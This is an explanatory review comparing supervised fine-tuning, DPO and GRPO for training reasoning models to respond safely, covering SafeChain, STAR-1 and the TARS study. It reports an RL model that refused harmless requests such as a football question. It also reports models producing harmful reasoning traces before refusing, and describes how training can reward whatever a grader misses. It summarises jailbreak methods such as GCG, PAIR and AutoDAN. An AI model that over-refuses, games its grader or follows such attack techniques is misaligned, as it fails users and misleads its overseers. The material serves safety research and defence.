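# Supervised fine-tuning versus reinforcement learning in safety reasoning training: what controlled comparisons show

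## The recipes, the training signals and the tests

Safety reasoning training teaches a language model to reason in writing, before it answers, about whether a request is harmful and how to respond. Developers apply it to large reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before their final answer. Nearly every recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Supervised-only recipes stop there. Others add a second stage, in which the model learns from ranked pairs of responses, through direct preference optimization (DPO), or from scores on responses it has just written, through reinforcement learning (RL). The usual RL method in open work is group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

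Researchers disagree about how much RL adds to SFT. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), a model trained with RL scored as safer in nearly every category of the AttaQ benchmark than a model fine-tuned on STAR-1, a popular set of 1,000 examples of safe reasoning. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that RL adds little. A team at Google applied only SFT to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and was surprised to find that they scored very close to the production models on safety benchmarks.

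Neither result isolates the effect of a safety RL stage. The Gemini comparison removes everything Google does after SFT, whatever its purpose, and *Beyond SFT* compares a complete training recipe with SFT on an existing dataset. Recipes differ in their examples, compute and graders as well as their training signal, and any of these differences could explain why one performs better.

### Why safety training reached the reasoning trace

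OpenAI brought large reasoning models into wide use in 2024 with o1, which "can produce a long chain of thought before responding to the user", according to its system card. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed in January 2025 with R1. Anyone can download R1's weights and read its reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its final answer, whereas OpenAI hides the traces of its o-series models. DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's responses. Researchers often use these R1-Distill models, which have 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, in open safety experiments.

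Older safety training mostly taught models to begin a response with a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued that this training changes little beyond the first few tokens, so attacks that get the model past them often succeed. A reasoning trace adds hundreds or thousands of tokens between the request and the answer, and the older training covered none of them.

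*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve large reasoning models on two sets of harmful prompts. StrongREJECT contains plain requests that violate usage policies, and WildJailbreak contains adversarially disguised requests. No model did well on both. QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba's Qwen team, gave safe responses to 97.1% of the StrongREJECT prompts but only 64.0% of the WildJailbreak ones. R1 scored 84.7% and 62.8%. The distilled models responded safely to far fewer of the plain requests, from 19.2% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55.3% at 70 billion.

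Some of that weakness may have nothing to do with reasoning. DeepSeek built most of the distilled models on versions of Qwen and Llama that had never had thorough safety training, so they had little safety training to lose. The exception is the 70-billion-parameter model, which was built on the thoroughly safety-trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared those two models on 350 pairs of responses that an automatic safety check had flagged, with GPT-4o picking the safer response in each pair. The Instruct model won 45.7% of the comparisons outright, and the team concluded that safety had degraded after fine-tuning on long reasoning.

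They also had a judge model (a model that labels responses as harmful, safe or refusing) grade the trace and the answer separately in responses from the R1 family. On StrongREJECT, 22.4% of the responses had an unsafe trace but a safe answer, so a user who can read the trace still gets the harmful material. The published shares imply that an unsafe answer followed about 61% of unsafe traces on StrongREJECT and 82% on WildJailbreak, compared with 4% and 12% of safe traces.

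Those figures are correlations, and a hard prompt could make both the trace and the answer worse. A second experiment gives stronger evidence of causation. Jiang and colleagues forced R1 models to begin with an empty trace, which improved safety more than any other setting they tried without training. So the models had some ability to refuse that the long trace was undermining. However, forcing the models to think for much longer than usual also helped, perhaps because they had time to reconsider. Removing the trace gives up the reasoning the model was built to do, and lengthening it makes each answer more expensive to generate. Training the model to write a better trace avoids both problems, if it works.

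### Deliberative alignment and its stage ablation

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes the recipe that most later work copies or reacts to. Developers teach a model the text of a safety policy and have it reason over that text before answering. Earlier methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI also start from written policies, but developers use the policy only to label responses as better or worse, and the model has to infer the rules from the labels.

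The recipe starts with a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful without any safety data. For each safety prompt, OpenAI put the policy text for the relevant category into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, so that the model's reasoning trace would discuss the policy. OpenAI then used a reward model, which scores responses and was given the same policy text, to filter out poor responses. No human wrote or labelled any of the responses. Finally, OpenAI deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining traces and answers. Without the policy in the prompt, the model can reproduce the traces only by drawing the rules from its own parameters. This technique is known as context distillation.

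In the second stage, OpenAI ran RL using scores from the policy-aware reward model. A sample trace from o1 illustrates the result. A user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask for advice on untraceable payments, and includes instructions meant to make the model comply. The model decodes the message, identifies the cipher as a trick, works through the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

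OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both resisting jailbreaks and avoiding over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they look harmful. The other three were ordinary language models that didn't produce long reasoning traces. The comparison is good evidence about o1 as a finished product, but it doesn't show what effect either stage of its training had.

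Evidence about what each stage contributes has to come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures what changes. Melody Guan and colleagues, who wrote the technical paper behind the announcement, ran ablations. According to their introduction, quoted in English in the Chinese annotated edition *LLMs之o3*, supervision of the reasoning process "provides a strong prior", and RL on outcomes "refines the CoT safety reasoning", where CoT stands for chain of thought. On this account, SFT gives the model the habit of consulting the policy, and RL improves how the model uses it. The introduction's summary gives no size for either effect, and the announcement gives no separate scores for a model with SFT only, RL only or both.

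Numbers are available only from an imitation, *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025), which applied a similar two-stage recipe to models that read images as well as text and tested each stage alone against three jailbreak attacks.

| Training | Average safe responses, three attacks | Safe responses, MML-M attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.9% | not given |
| RL only | 81.6% | 59.5% |
| SFT only | 90.2% | 90.5% |
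| SFT, then RL | near-perfect | 97.0% |

SFT alone produces most of the improvement, and RL then adds 6.5 points on the MML-M attack. RL alone does much worse on that attack, probably because the SFT examples showed the model how to reflect on a draft in light of a policy, which a model rarely discovers by chance. This fits the roles Guan and colleagues describe for SFT and RL. However, this is one ablation on vision-language models, with so little room for improvement above 90% that a strong RL stage and a weak one would get similar scores.

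Outsiders could not repeat the original experiment because OpenAI did not release the training prompts, the traces or the policy texts. Its announcement also omits the number of examples and the amount of compute, although the paper calls the RL stage "high-compute". Researchers who wanted to study the recipe had to rebuild it themselves, and they began with supervised fine-tuning, which takes less compute than RL.

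### SafeChain and STAR-1

Jiang and colleagues released SafeChain in February 2025 and describe it as the first safety training set with long reasoning traces. It has about 40,000 examples. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill models on it and found that the models responded more safely and largely kept their scores in mathematics and coding.

Two months later, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) released *STAR-1*, a dataset one-fortieth the size of SafeChain. They judged that SafeChain had a limited effect on safety, and complained that earlier work on deliberative alignment had supplied no concrete policies or datasets. They wrote policies for eight categories of harm, including harassment and intellectual property, based on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy states an objective and a set of rules for responding.

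Wang and colleagues started with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 existing sources, some written by humans, some generated by machines and some built from templates. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into the eight categories, and DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a trace and an answer for each, with the matching policy in its prompt. GPT-4o scored the results on whether the trace and answer were safe, whether the trace applied only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was sound and agreed with the answer. They kept only the 2,368 examples that scored ten out of ten on all of these.

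The last cut, to 1,000 examples, was meant to balance the dataset across sources and harm categories. They gave each example a discard score. If its source's share of the dataset and its harm category's share were both at or above average, the score was the product of the two shares; otherwise it was zero. They repeatedly removed the highest-scoring example and recalculated the scores until 1,000 remained. This reduced over-represented combinations of source and category first and preserved rare ones.

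Training on the result takes very little compute. Five passes through 1,000 examples in batches of 128 update the model's parameters about forty times, and Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in 45 minutes on eight mid-range graphics processors. Averaged over four safety benchmarks, the share of safe responses rose from 45.4% to 93.3% for the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and from 55.7% to 94.6% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Reasoning ability fell slightly on average.

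STAR-1, with 1,000 examples, differs from SafeChain, with 40,000, in its policies and strict filtering as well as its size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. STAR-1's instructions are also all harmful, so a model can fit them perfectly without practising how to recognise and answer a harmless question that sounds alarming.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats both datasets as following the deliberative alignment approach. Later experiments raise some doubt about what such datasets teach. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that short or template-based reasoning made models about as safe as long, elaborate traces did. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* found that referring a model to extensive written rules improved harmlessness only inconsistently and made the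 model less helpful, while training on simple rules with illustrative cases worked better. Perhaps much of what SFT teaches is simply to consider whether a request is harmful before answering, and the details of the policy matter less than OpenAI's account implies.

The open datasets also differ from the original in who writes the traces. OpenAI's model learned from its own responses to prompts that contained the policy, whereas a model trained on STAR-1 learns from R1, a much larger model with its own style. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied this gap across 42 teacher-student pairings, using the pool of 41,000 prompts behind STAR-1. Larger teachers wrote safer traces, but their students were not proportionally safer, and some strong teachers improved some students only slightly. Students that imitated small teachers lost a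 good deal of general ability.

### What SFT, DPO and GRPO optimize

Let x be a prompt, y a response made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives to that response. In safety reasoning training the response includes the trace. SFT minimizes

loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is to say that at each position the model sees the prompt and the example so far, and training raises the probability of the example's next token. The method needs examples and nothing else. Every token carries the same weight, so when a trace of a thousand tokens precedes a refusal of fifty, about 95% of the loss comes from the trace. The loss also contains no notion of a bad response. If the teacher's trace has a flaw in it, the student learns the flaw as diligently as the rest.

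DPO needs pairs: a better response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻ to the same prompt. It also needs a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which the stage starts. Write π₀ for the reference, σ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β for a constant that sets how strongly the reference holds the model back. The loss is

loss = − log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

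The first logarithm measures how much likelier the better response has become since the stage began, and the second does the same for the worse one. Both are zero at the start, when the loss is log 2 (about 0.69), and the loss falls as the first rises relative to the second. Because the loss depends only on the difference between them, it can fall even while both responses become less likely, as long as the worse one drops faster. Compared with SFT, DPO adds information about what to avoid. It draws no new samples during training, so if the two responses came from another model, DPO may teach the model being trained to avoid mistakes it would never have made.

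GRPO drops the written examples. The developer supplies prompts and a reward, some rule or judge that turns a response into a number. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses, called rollouts, and the reward scores them as r₁ to r_G, where G is the size of the group. Each rollout then gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

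Suppose a harmful prompt produces eight rollouts, and a judge gives reward 1 to the two safe ones and 0 to the other six. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each safe rollout gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each unsafe one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the variance gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Training then makes the tokens of the safe rollouts more likely and those of the unsafe ones less likely.

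When a share p of the rollouts is safe, each safe rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each unsafe one gets −√(p/(1 − p)), so the rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute terms. A single safe rollout among eight gets +2.65, and a single unsafe one gets −2.65. GRPO therefore mostly reinforces rare successes early in training and mostly suppresses rare failures later. When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, which is a major problem for safety training.

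The full objective adds two restraints. Let R be the probability that the current model gives to a token, divided by the probability under the copy of the model that wrote the rollout. GRPO maximizes the average, over all tokens of all rollouts, of

min( R × Aᵢ , clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The clip keeps R within a small distance ε of 1, so that a single batch cannot change the model much. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes the model according to how far its predictions have moved from those of the reference.

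All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, which is a crude signal for safety reasoning. If the judge sees only the final answer, a rollout with a harmful trace and a refusal gets the full reward, and training makes both more likely. Such responses made up more than a fifth of those Jiang and colleagues collected on StrongREJECT.

| | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer supplies | Prompts with example responses | Prompts with a better and a worse response | Prompts and a reward |
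| Usual author of the responses | A stronger model | The model before this stage, or another model | The model as it currently is |
| What the signal contains | The right next token, at every position | Which of two whole responses is better | One number per rollout |
| Main running cost | Training updates | Training updates, plus a reference model | Writing and judging rollouts, plus training updates |

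Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from another model or an earlier copy. SFT on R1's traces is off-policy and GRPO is on-policy. The objective doesn't determine the source of the responses, since developers can also run SFT on responses the model wrote itself, as OpenAI did. Comparing SFT on a teacher's traces with GRPO therefore changes both the objective and the source of the responses.

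Most recipes run a short SFT stage before GRPO, called a warm start, so that some of the rollouts are worth rewarding. Pathmanathan and Huang trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models this way, using SFT on a teacher's filtered traces and then GRPO. They also sampled eight responses per harmful prompt from models that had only had SFT. Many of the prompts on which the model failed at the first try got a safe response more than half the time. GRPO needs groups like these, which mix safe and unsafe responses. The models were still inconsistent after GRPO, and choosing among eight samples by how far each had moved from the original model's internal state cut successful attacks by between 22% and 48%, depending on the benchmark.

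Designing the reward takes the most judgement. If it counts only safe responses to harmful prompts, the best policy is to refuse every request. Developers guard against this by including harmless prompts and rewarding the model for answering them. OpenAI later kept the two stages of deliberative alignment but changed the reward to penalize unsafe output according to its severity and otherwise reward helpfulness. Pathmanathan and Huang used one model, Llama-3-Guard-8B, to filter the SFT data, reward the rollouts and grade the finished models. They chose it for accuracy and cost. Because GRPO trains directly on the grader's verdicts, including its errors, the final score cannot distinguish a safer model from one that has learned what the grader misses. SFT with the same filter has a milder form of this problem.

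### Tests of harm, over-refusal and ability

The main measure of safety is the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a response judged harmful. When the prompts are attacks, researchers call it the attack success rate. Some papers instead report the share of safe responses, which is 100% minus that rate.

| Test | Contents |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | Requests for harmful behaviour, with a standard way to run automated attacks on them |
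| StrongREJECT | 313 plain requests that violate usage policies |
| WildJailbreak | Adversarial prompts that a language model wrote, with tactics from real users' conversations |
| XSTest | Harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, with harmful ones for contrast |
| AIME | A hard American school mathematics competition; the 2024 set has 30 problems |
| MATH500 | 500 competition mathematics problems |
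| GSM8K | Primary-school arithmetic in words |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions; the Diamond subset has 198 |
| HumanEval | 164 short programming tasks, with automatic tests |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent contest programming problems, dated so that researchers can exclude those a model may have seen |

HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak measure harm, and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on all three. A paper that reports only these benchmarks therefore shows very little. XSTest detects blanket refusal by testing whether a model also refuses safe prompts.

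Scores on each harm benchmark also depend on how responses are sampled and counted. Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and reported both the share of individual responses that were safe and the share of prompts for which all five were safe. For the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on a small StrongREJECT set, these were 47.7% and 18.3%. The second figure is the relevant one when an attacker can retry a prompt. They also found that safety fell as they raised the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. STAR-1's results instead come from a single response per prompt at temperature zero.

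Studies now almost always use a judge model to decide which responses are harmful. Jiang and colleagues checked four automatic judges against human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. Llama-Guard, Meta's safety classifier, agreed with the human labels 88.2% of the time, HarmBench's own judge 80.9%, OpenAI's moderation service 80.5%, and a simple search for refusal phrases 70.2%. Even Llama-Guard got about one response in eight wrong, so a gap of two or three points between recipes could come from the judge.

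Tests also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. A held-out attack, meaning an attack type or prompt set absent from the safety training data, is a far more informative test of a recipe than a familiar one. Overlap is easy to miss. The pool from which Wang and colleagues drew STAR-1 included HarmBench prompts, which is a reason to be careful with HarmBench scores for any model trained on STAR-1. Pathmanathan and Huang report no overlap between STAR-1's larger pool and StrongREJECT or WildJailbreak's test prompts.

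Researchers also generate attacks automatically, and five methods recur in this literature:

- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses a model's internal gradients to search for a string of text that makes it more likely to comply when added to a request.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite a request over several rounds in response to the target's replies.
- AutoDAN runs an evolutionary search over readable prompts, keeping and recombining those that work best.
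- PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts) rewords requests with techniques of persuasion from social science.
- TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) extends the approach of PAIR by exploring several lines of rewriting at once and dropping the weak ones.

Attack success rates depend heavily on whether researchers search for new prompts against each trained model or reuse prompts that once worked on another model. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) searched against each trained model, using methods in the style of AutoDAN and GCG. SFT lowered the attack success rate by roughly 24 to 26 percentage points, but between 28% and 58% of the attacks still succeeded against the best trained model in each setting. Scores above 90% on fixed prompts, like STAR-1's, don't show how well a model resists an attacker who adapts.

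The remaining benchmarks measure the safety tax, which is the loss of mathematics, coding or other reasoning ability caused by safety training. It equals a model's score on a test before safety training minus its score on the same test afterwards. The name follows "alignment tax", an older and broader term for any performance that a developer gives up by using a safer method. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* argues that such losses matter because pressure to deploy the most capable model may keep developers from adopting a method that lowers performance. It also reports a case of a negative tax, in which the safer method improved results in mathematics.

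Small losses of ability from safety training are hard to measure. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so three answers can raise or lower a model's score by ten points. MATH500 scores are steadier because each problem is worth only 0.2 points. GSM8K is easy enough for current models that it mostly detects severe damage. If a developer mixes mathematics problems into the RL stage, practice on them may also offset the harm done by the safety data. A measured loss near zero could then be due more to the extra mathematics than to RL doing less harm.

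## A comparison of SFT, DPO and RL at matched training compute

An experiment that isolates the training signal has to give SFT, DPO and GRPO the same starting model, the same prompts and about the same amount of training. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They built an RL recipe called TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety) and trained three alternatives for comparison.

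TARS gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. However, the team trained the SFT and DPO models at a very high learning rate, which makes each update change a model's parameters more, and both models lost most of their mathematical ability. Some of RL's lead may therefore be due to poor settings for SFT and DPO.

### The four training methods

All four methods start from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that follows instructions but doesn't write long reasoning traces. Kim and colleagues first gave it a warm start. They took 1,000 harmful prompts from three public datasets, collected four responses to each from DeepSeek-R1, and dropped those with empty traces, which left about 3,600 examples. They didn't require the responses to be safe, because this stage was only meant to teach the model the format and habits of reasoning.

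The second stage uses 2,000 prompts, in five mixes that range from 10% to 90% harmful. Some of the harmful prompts come from public datasets. The rest come from rainbow teaming, an automated search that looks for prompts that work on the warm-started model for each combination of ten kinds of risk and twelve styles of attack. Half of the harmless prompts are ordinary requests, and half come from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful.

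| Method | Reasoning trace | Training signal for each prompt | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Yes | Eight responses from DeepSeek-R1 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| DPO | Yes | Four pairs, from eight responses ranked by the TARS reward | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| TARS (GRPO) | Yes | Eight rollouts scored by the TARS reward | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| RL without reasoning (GRPO) | No | Eight rollouts scored by the TARS reward | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

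SFT, DPO and TARS continue from the same warm-started model. RL without reasoning starts from a different model, warm-started on R1's answers with the reasoning traces removed. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *TARS* project page, the methods use the same prompts and "a similar amount of compute". Each method makes three passes over 2,000 prompts with eight responses per prompt, so each learns from 48,000 responses. This count does not include the compute used to generate them.

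Kim and colleagues trained the DPO model with a variant of DPO that adds an SFT loss, with a weight of three, on the better response in each pair. This is probably closer to SFT on the better responses, with an extra push away from the rejected ones, than to plain DPO. That may be why the DPO model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge are so close to the SFT model's.

The TARS reward has separate parts for harmful and harmless prompts. For a harmful prompt, OpenAI's moderation service scores the answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as hate and violence. If the highest score is below 0.1, the reward is 1; otherwise it is 1 minus the highest score. For example, an answer whose highest score is 0.87 for violence gets a reward of 0.13. For a harmless prompt, a general preference model rates how well the answer does the task, and a function maps the rating to the same 0-to-1 range. In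 either case, a response that breaks the reasoning format gets a reward of 0.

The moderation service scores only the answer, so a harmful trace doesn't lower the model's reward. But the final safety scores come from a different grader, HarmBench's own classifier, so TARS can't do well merely by exploiting the moderation service's mistakes. Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments lack this safeguard.

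### Safety and over-refusal across five mixes

Kim and colleagues measured safety on HarmBench's 400 harmful behaviours under four attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP. They ran a fresh search against each trained model for every attack except PAP. Their safety score is the defense success rate, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. To measure over-refusal, they used the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answers.

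Each method produces five models, one per mix, and each model's pair of scores is a point on that method's curve. One method beats another if its models answer more harmless prompts at the same level of safety.

TARS had the best curve, and RL without reasoning came second, ahead of SFT with reasoning. On average over the four attacks, switching from SFT to RL helped more than adding reasoning traces, and doing both helped most. The comparison between TARS and RL without reasoning is the best controlled in the study because both use the same algorithm, reward, learning rate and prompts. It is good evidence that reasoning helps a model trained with RL.

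The mix of prompts had a large effect on the RL models and little on the SFT and DPO models. As the share of harmful prompts rose, TARS models became safer, refused more often and wrote shorter traces, while the SFT and DPO models hardly became safer. Kim and colleagues argue that SFT overfits to its training prompts and generalizes poorly, whereas a model that explores under a reward learns to adapt to each request.

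R1's weaknesses could also explain why extra harmful prompts helped SFT so little. The SFT model learns to copy R1's responses, and Jiang and colleagues found that R1 often complies with adversarial prompts, so adding harmful prompts adds unsafe examples as well as safe ones. GRPO's reward discourages unsafe responses whatever their source. Filtering R1's responses would distinguish this explanation from overfitting, and Kim and colleagues later tried that.

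Kim and colleagues also compared TARS with other groups' models. It had a better trade-off than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has more than five times as many parameters, and a slightly better one than a Llama model of similar size with circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts a model's internal states when it begins to produce harmful text. Because these comparisons are between finished models, they provide little evidence about SFT and RL, but they show how easily contamination can distort a measure of over-refusal. The released circuit-breaker models had XSTest in their training data, and when they retrained the Mistral version without XSTest, it answered a far smaller share of harmless prompts.

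Two further measurements offer weak evidence about why TARS works. For the first, Kim and colleagues projected each model's internal representations of GCG attack prompts and harmless XSTest prompts onto a plane, then measured the gap between the two groups. The gaps were 2.21 for TARS, 1.45 for DPO, 1.03 for SFT and 0.88 for RL without reasoning, according to Carnegie Mellon University's page. The team infers that TARS learns to tell attacks from harmless requests before it starts to reason. But RL without reasoning had the smallest gap and still came second on the average trade-off, so the gap is a poor guide to how a model behaves. Projection onto a plane can also distort distances.

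The second measurement is trace length. On Sorry-Bench, a set of harmful prompts in four broad groups, the TARS model's traces averaged 290 tokens for hate speech and 457 for requests for unqualified advice, where the right response is less obvious. Using longer traces for harder cases is sensible, but these figures cover only TARS, so an SFT model might do the same.

### GCG, PAIR and the reasoning format

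RL without reasoning was safer than SFT with reasoning under PAIR but less safe under GCG, a difference that the average over four attacks does not show. TARS was the safest under both attacks.

Kim and colleagues aimed the two attacks at different parts of the response. GCG searches for a string that makes the model begin with a chosen phrase, such as "Sure, here is how to". Searching for a string that controls an answer more than 1,000 tokens later would take too much compute, so they had GCG force the phrase at the start of the trace, in place of the reasoning. PAIR targeted the final answer, because its attacking model received only that answer, not the trace.

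They then checked whether each response kept the reasoning format, which they defined as containing the marker that closes the trace. These results are for the models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

| | TARS | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GCG: responses that kept the format | 68.65% | 91.85% |
| GCG: defense success when the format held | 92.79% | 82.73% |
| GCG: defense success when the format broke | 83.82% | 78.90% |
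| PAIR: responses that kept the format | 99.89% | 94.79% |
| PAIR: defense success when the format held | 94.45% | 72.97% |

GCG broke the format of almost a third of TARS's responses but only about a twelfth of SFT's, so looking only at responses that kept the format compares the two models on different sets of prompts. Weighting the figures by how often the format held gives overall defense success under GCG of about 90% for TARS and 82% for SFT. PAIR seldom broke the format, and TARS leads by at least 20 points overall under PAIR, regardless of how SFT did on the responses that broke format. TARS's advantage over SFT is therefore much larger against PAIR's fluent rewording than against GCG's strings.

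The GCG figures also need care because Kim and colleagues graded only the text after the marker that closes the reasoning trace. In some of TARS's responses to GCG, the model wrote a harmful answer where the trace should have been, closed the trace, and then refused, which counted as a successful defense. One such response contains an eight-step guide to disabling the GPS tracker on a rental scooter, followed by a polite refusal, and anyone who could read the trace would still have the guide.

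Kim and colleagues suggest that SFT with reasoning beat RL without reasoning under GCG because a model with a reasoning trace can recover after the attack forces out a harmful passage, whereas a model without one has already given its only answer. If so, part of SFT's advantage under GCG depends on hiding the trace from the user.

The GCG attack was also weaker than it could have been. Kim and colleagues note that an attacker could instead force the model to begin a reasoning trace that leads towards a harmful answer, which would leave the format intact. They expect stronger attacks to hurt SFT and RL without reasoning as well, but they don't test this.

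### What made RL work

Kim and colleagues' first RL recipe failed. It used only harmful prompts, with the safety score as the reward. The reward soon reached its maximum, and responses became much shorter. On a harmful prompt, a thoughtful refusal, a blank response and an irrelevant remark all receive the maximum reward, so nothing in this setup favours careful reasoning.

The resulting model refused harmless requests too. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it briefly raised concerns in its trace about injuries and shooting in video games, then declined to explain. In a more extreme case, where the warm-start data included some empty traces, the model skipped reasoning entirely after RL and refused the football question in one sentence. GRPO had amplified the shortest traces in the warm start because such traces earned the reward as reliably as any others. The model trained on an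 even mix of prompts answered at length, although it gave some bad advice, such as aiming for the top of the crossbar.

Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. One mixed in harmless prompts and rewarded the model for answering them well, and the other applied the general preference model to harmful prompts too. Both produced similar trade-offs, but mixing gave developers a wider range of models to choose from, including safer ones that refuse more. Adding the OR-Bench prompts then reduced refusals further without making the models less safe.

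The warm start mattered as well. The team compared three versions of it, running RL after each.

| Warm start | Average reward on harmless prompts, before RL | Trade-off after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.893 | Worst |
| Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵, three passes (TARS) | 0.912 | Best |
| Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁴, six passes | 0.849 | Middle |

The heaviest warm start overfitted, with loss rising on examples outside the training set. Kim and colleagues argue that it also made the model favor one way of responding too strongly, which left RL with less to explore. As evidence, they report that the middle setting scored highest when they took the best of eight responses to each harmless prompt. That would suit GRPO, which needs varied rollouts. But the middle setting also had the highest average score, so the model may simply have been better before RL.

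The final RL recipe was tuned over several rounds. Its harmless prompts, split reward and warm-start learning rate all come from experiments that measured how well the model did after RL. SFT and DPO used the same prompts and warm start, but there was no comparable search for the settings that suit them.

### Mathematics, science and general knowledge

Kim and colleagues also took the four models trained on an even mix of prompts and tested them on GPQA, MATH500 and MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test across many subjects. They sampled 10 to 20 responses to each question, had GPT-4.1 mini compare each final answer with the correct one, and averaged the results.

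| Model | GPQA | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, before training | 24.2% | 61.0% | 35.1% |
| SFT | 29.6% | 10.0% | 19.0% |
| DPO | 29.0% | 8.0% | 19.5% |
| TARS | 34.0% | 69.0% | 33.2% |
| RL without reasoning | 30.2% | 80.0% | 38.9% |

The model's MATH500 score fell 51 points after SFT and 53 after DPO, but rose eight after TARS. GPQA is little use here because the original model did no better than guessing on its four-option questions. MMLU-Pro shows a similar pattern to MATH500 on a smaller scale, with scores falling about 16 points after SFT or DPO and two after TARS.

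RL without reasoning improved most on both of the informative tests, even though its model writes no separate reasoning trace. Its 19-point gain in mathematics is surprising for a recipe meant to improve safety. The gain may come from the ordinary requests in the training mix, since rewarding good answers to them could have taught the model to set out its work more carefully. These results don't suggest that a safety trace protects a model's other abilities, since RL without one protected them better.

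The SFT and DPO models' scores on MATH500 fell too far to treat the loss as an ordinary safety tax. Training on STAR-1, which also consists of R1's responses, reduced larger models' reasoning ability only slightly. The comparison is loose, because those models could already write long traces and trained on far fewer examples. But a drop from solving six problems in ten to one in ten probably means that training damaged the model more generally. This damage may also make the model worse at recognising disguised requests, which would lower its safety scores too.

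### The learning rate of SFT and DPO

After SFT had done badly, Kim and colleagues tried to improve it in two ways. First, they sampled 16 teacher responses to each prompt instead of eight, scored them with the TARS reward, and trained on the best eight, at learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. Second, they replaced the harmful prompts with those from the warm start and trained for six passes instead of three, at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴.

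Neither attempt produced a high defense success rate. The first attempt's failure suggests that R1's unsafe responses in the training data were not the only reason SFT was weak. Extra training didn't help either. Kim and colleagues conclude that SFT's performance depended more on the learning rate than on the choice of examples or the amount of compute.

This conclusion weakens Kim and colleagues' main comparison, because both learning rates they report for SFT are high. Their main SFT and DPO runs used 3 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate of the warm start. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025), which studies how SFT and DPO are related, describes 2 × 10⁻⁵ as the commonly used rate for SFT, one-fifteenth of the rate in those main runs. Lowering it further, to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for a Llama 3 model and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for a Mistral model, improved the models moderately after SFT and much more after a later DPO stage.

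Small models can often be trained at higher learning rates than those Llama and Mistral models, so 2 × 10⁻⁵ isn't a strict standard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The warm-start experiment is stronger evidence, because Kim and colleagues found that the same small model overfitted at 1 × 10⁻⁴ and then ran their main SFT comparison at three times that rate. However, the warm-start model also made more passes over a smaller dataset.

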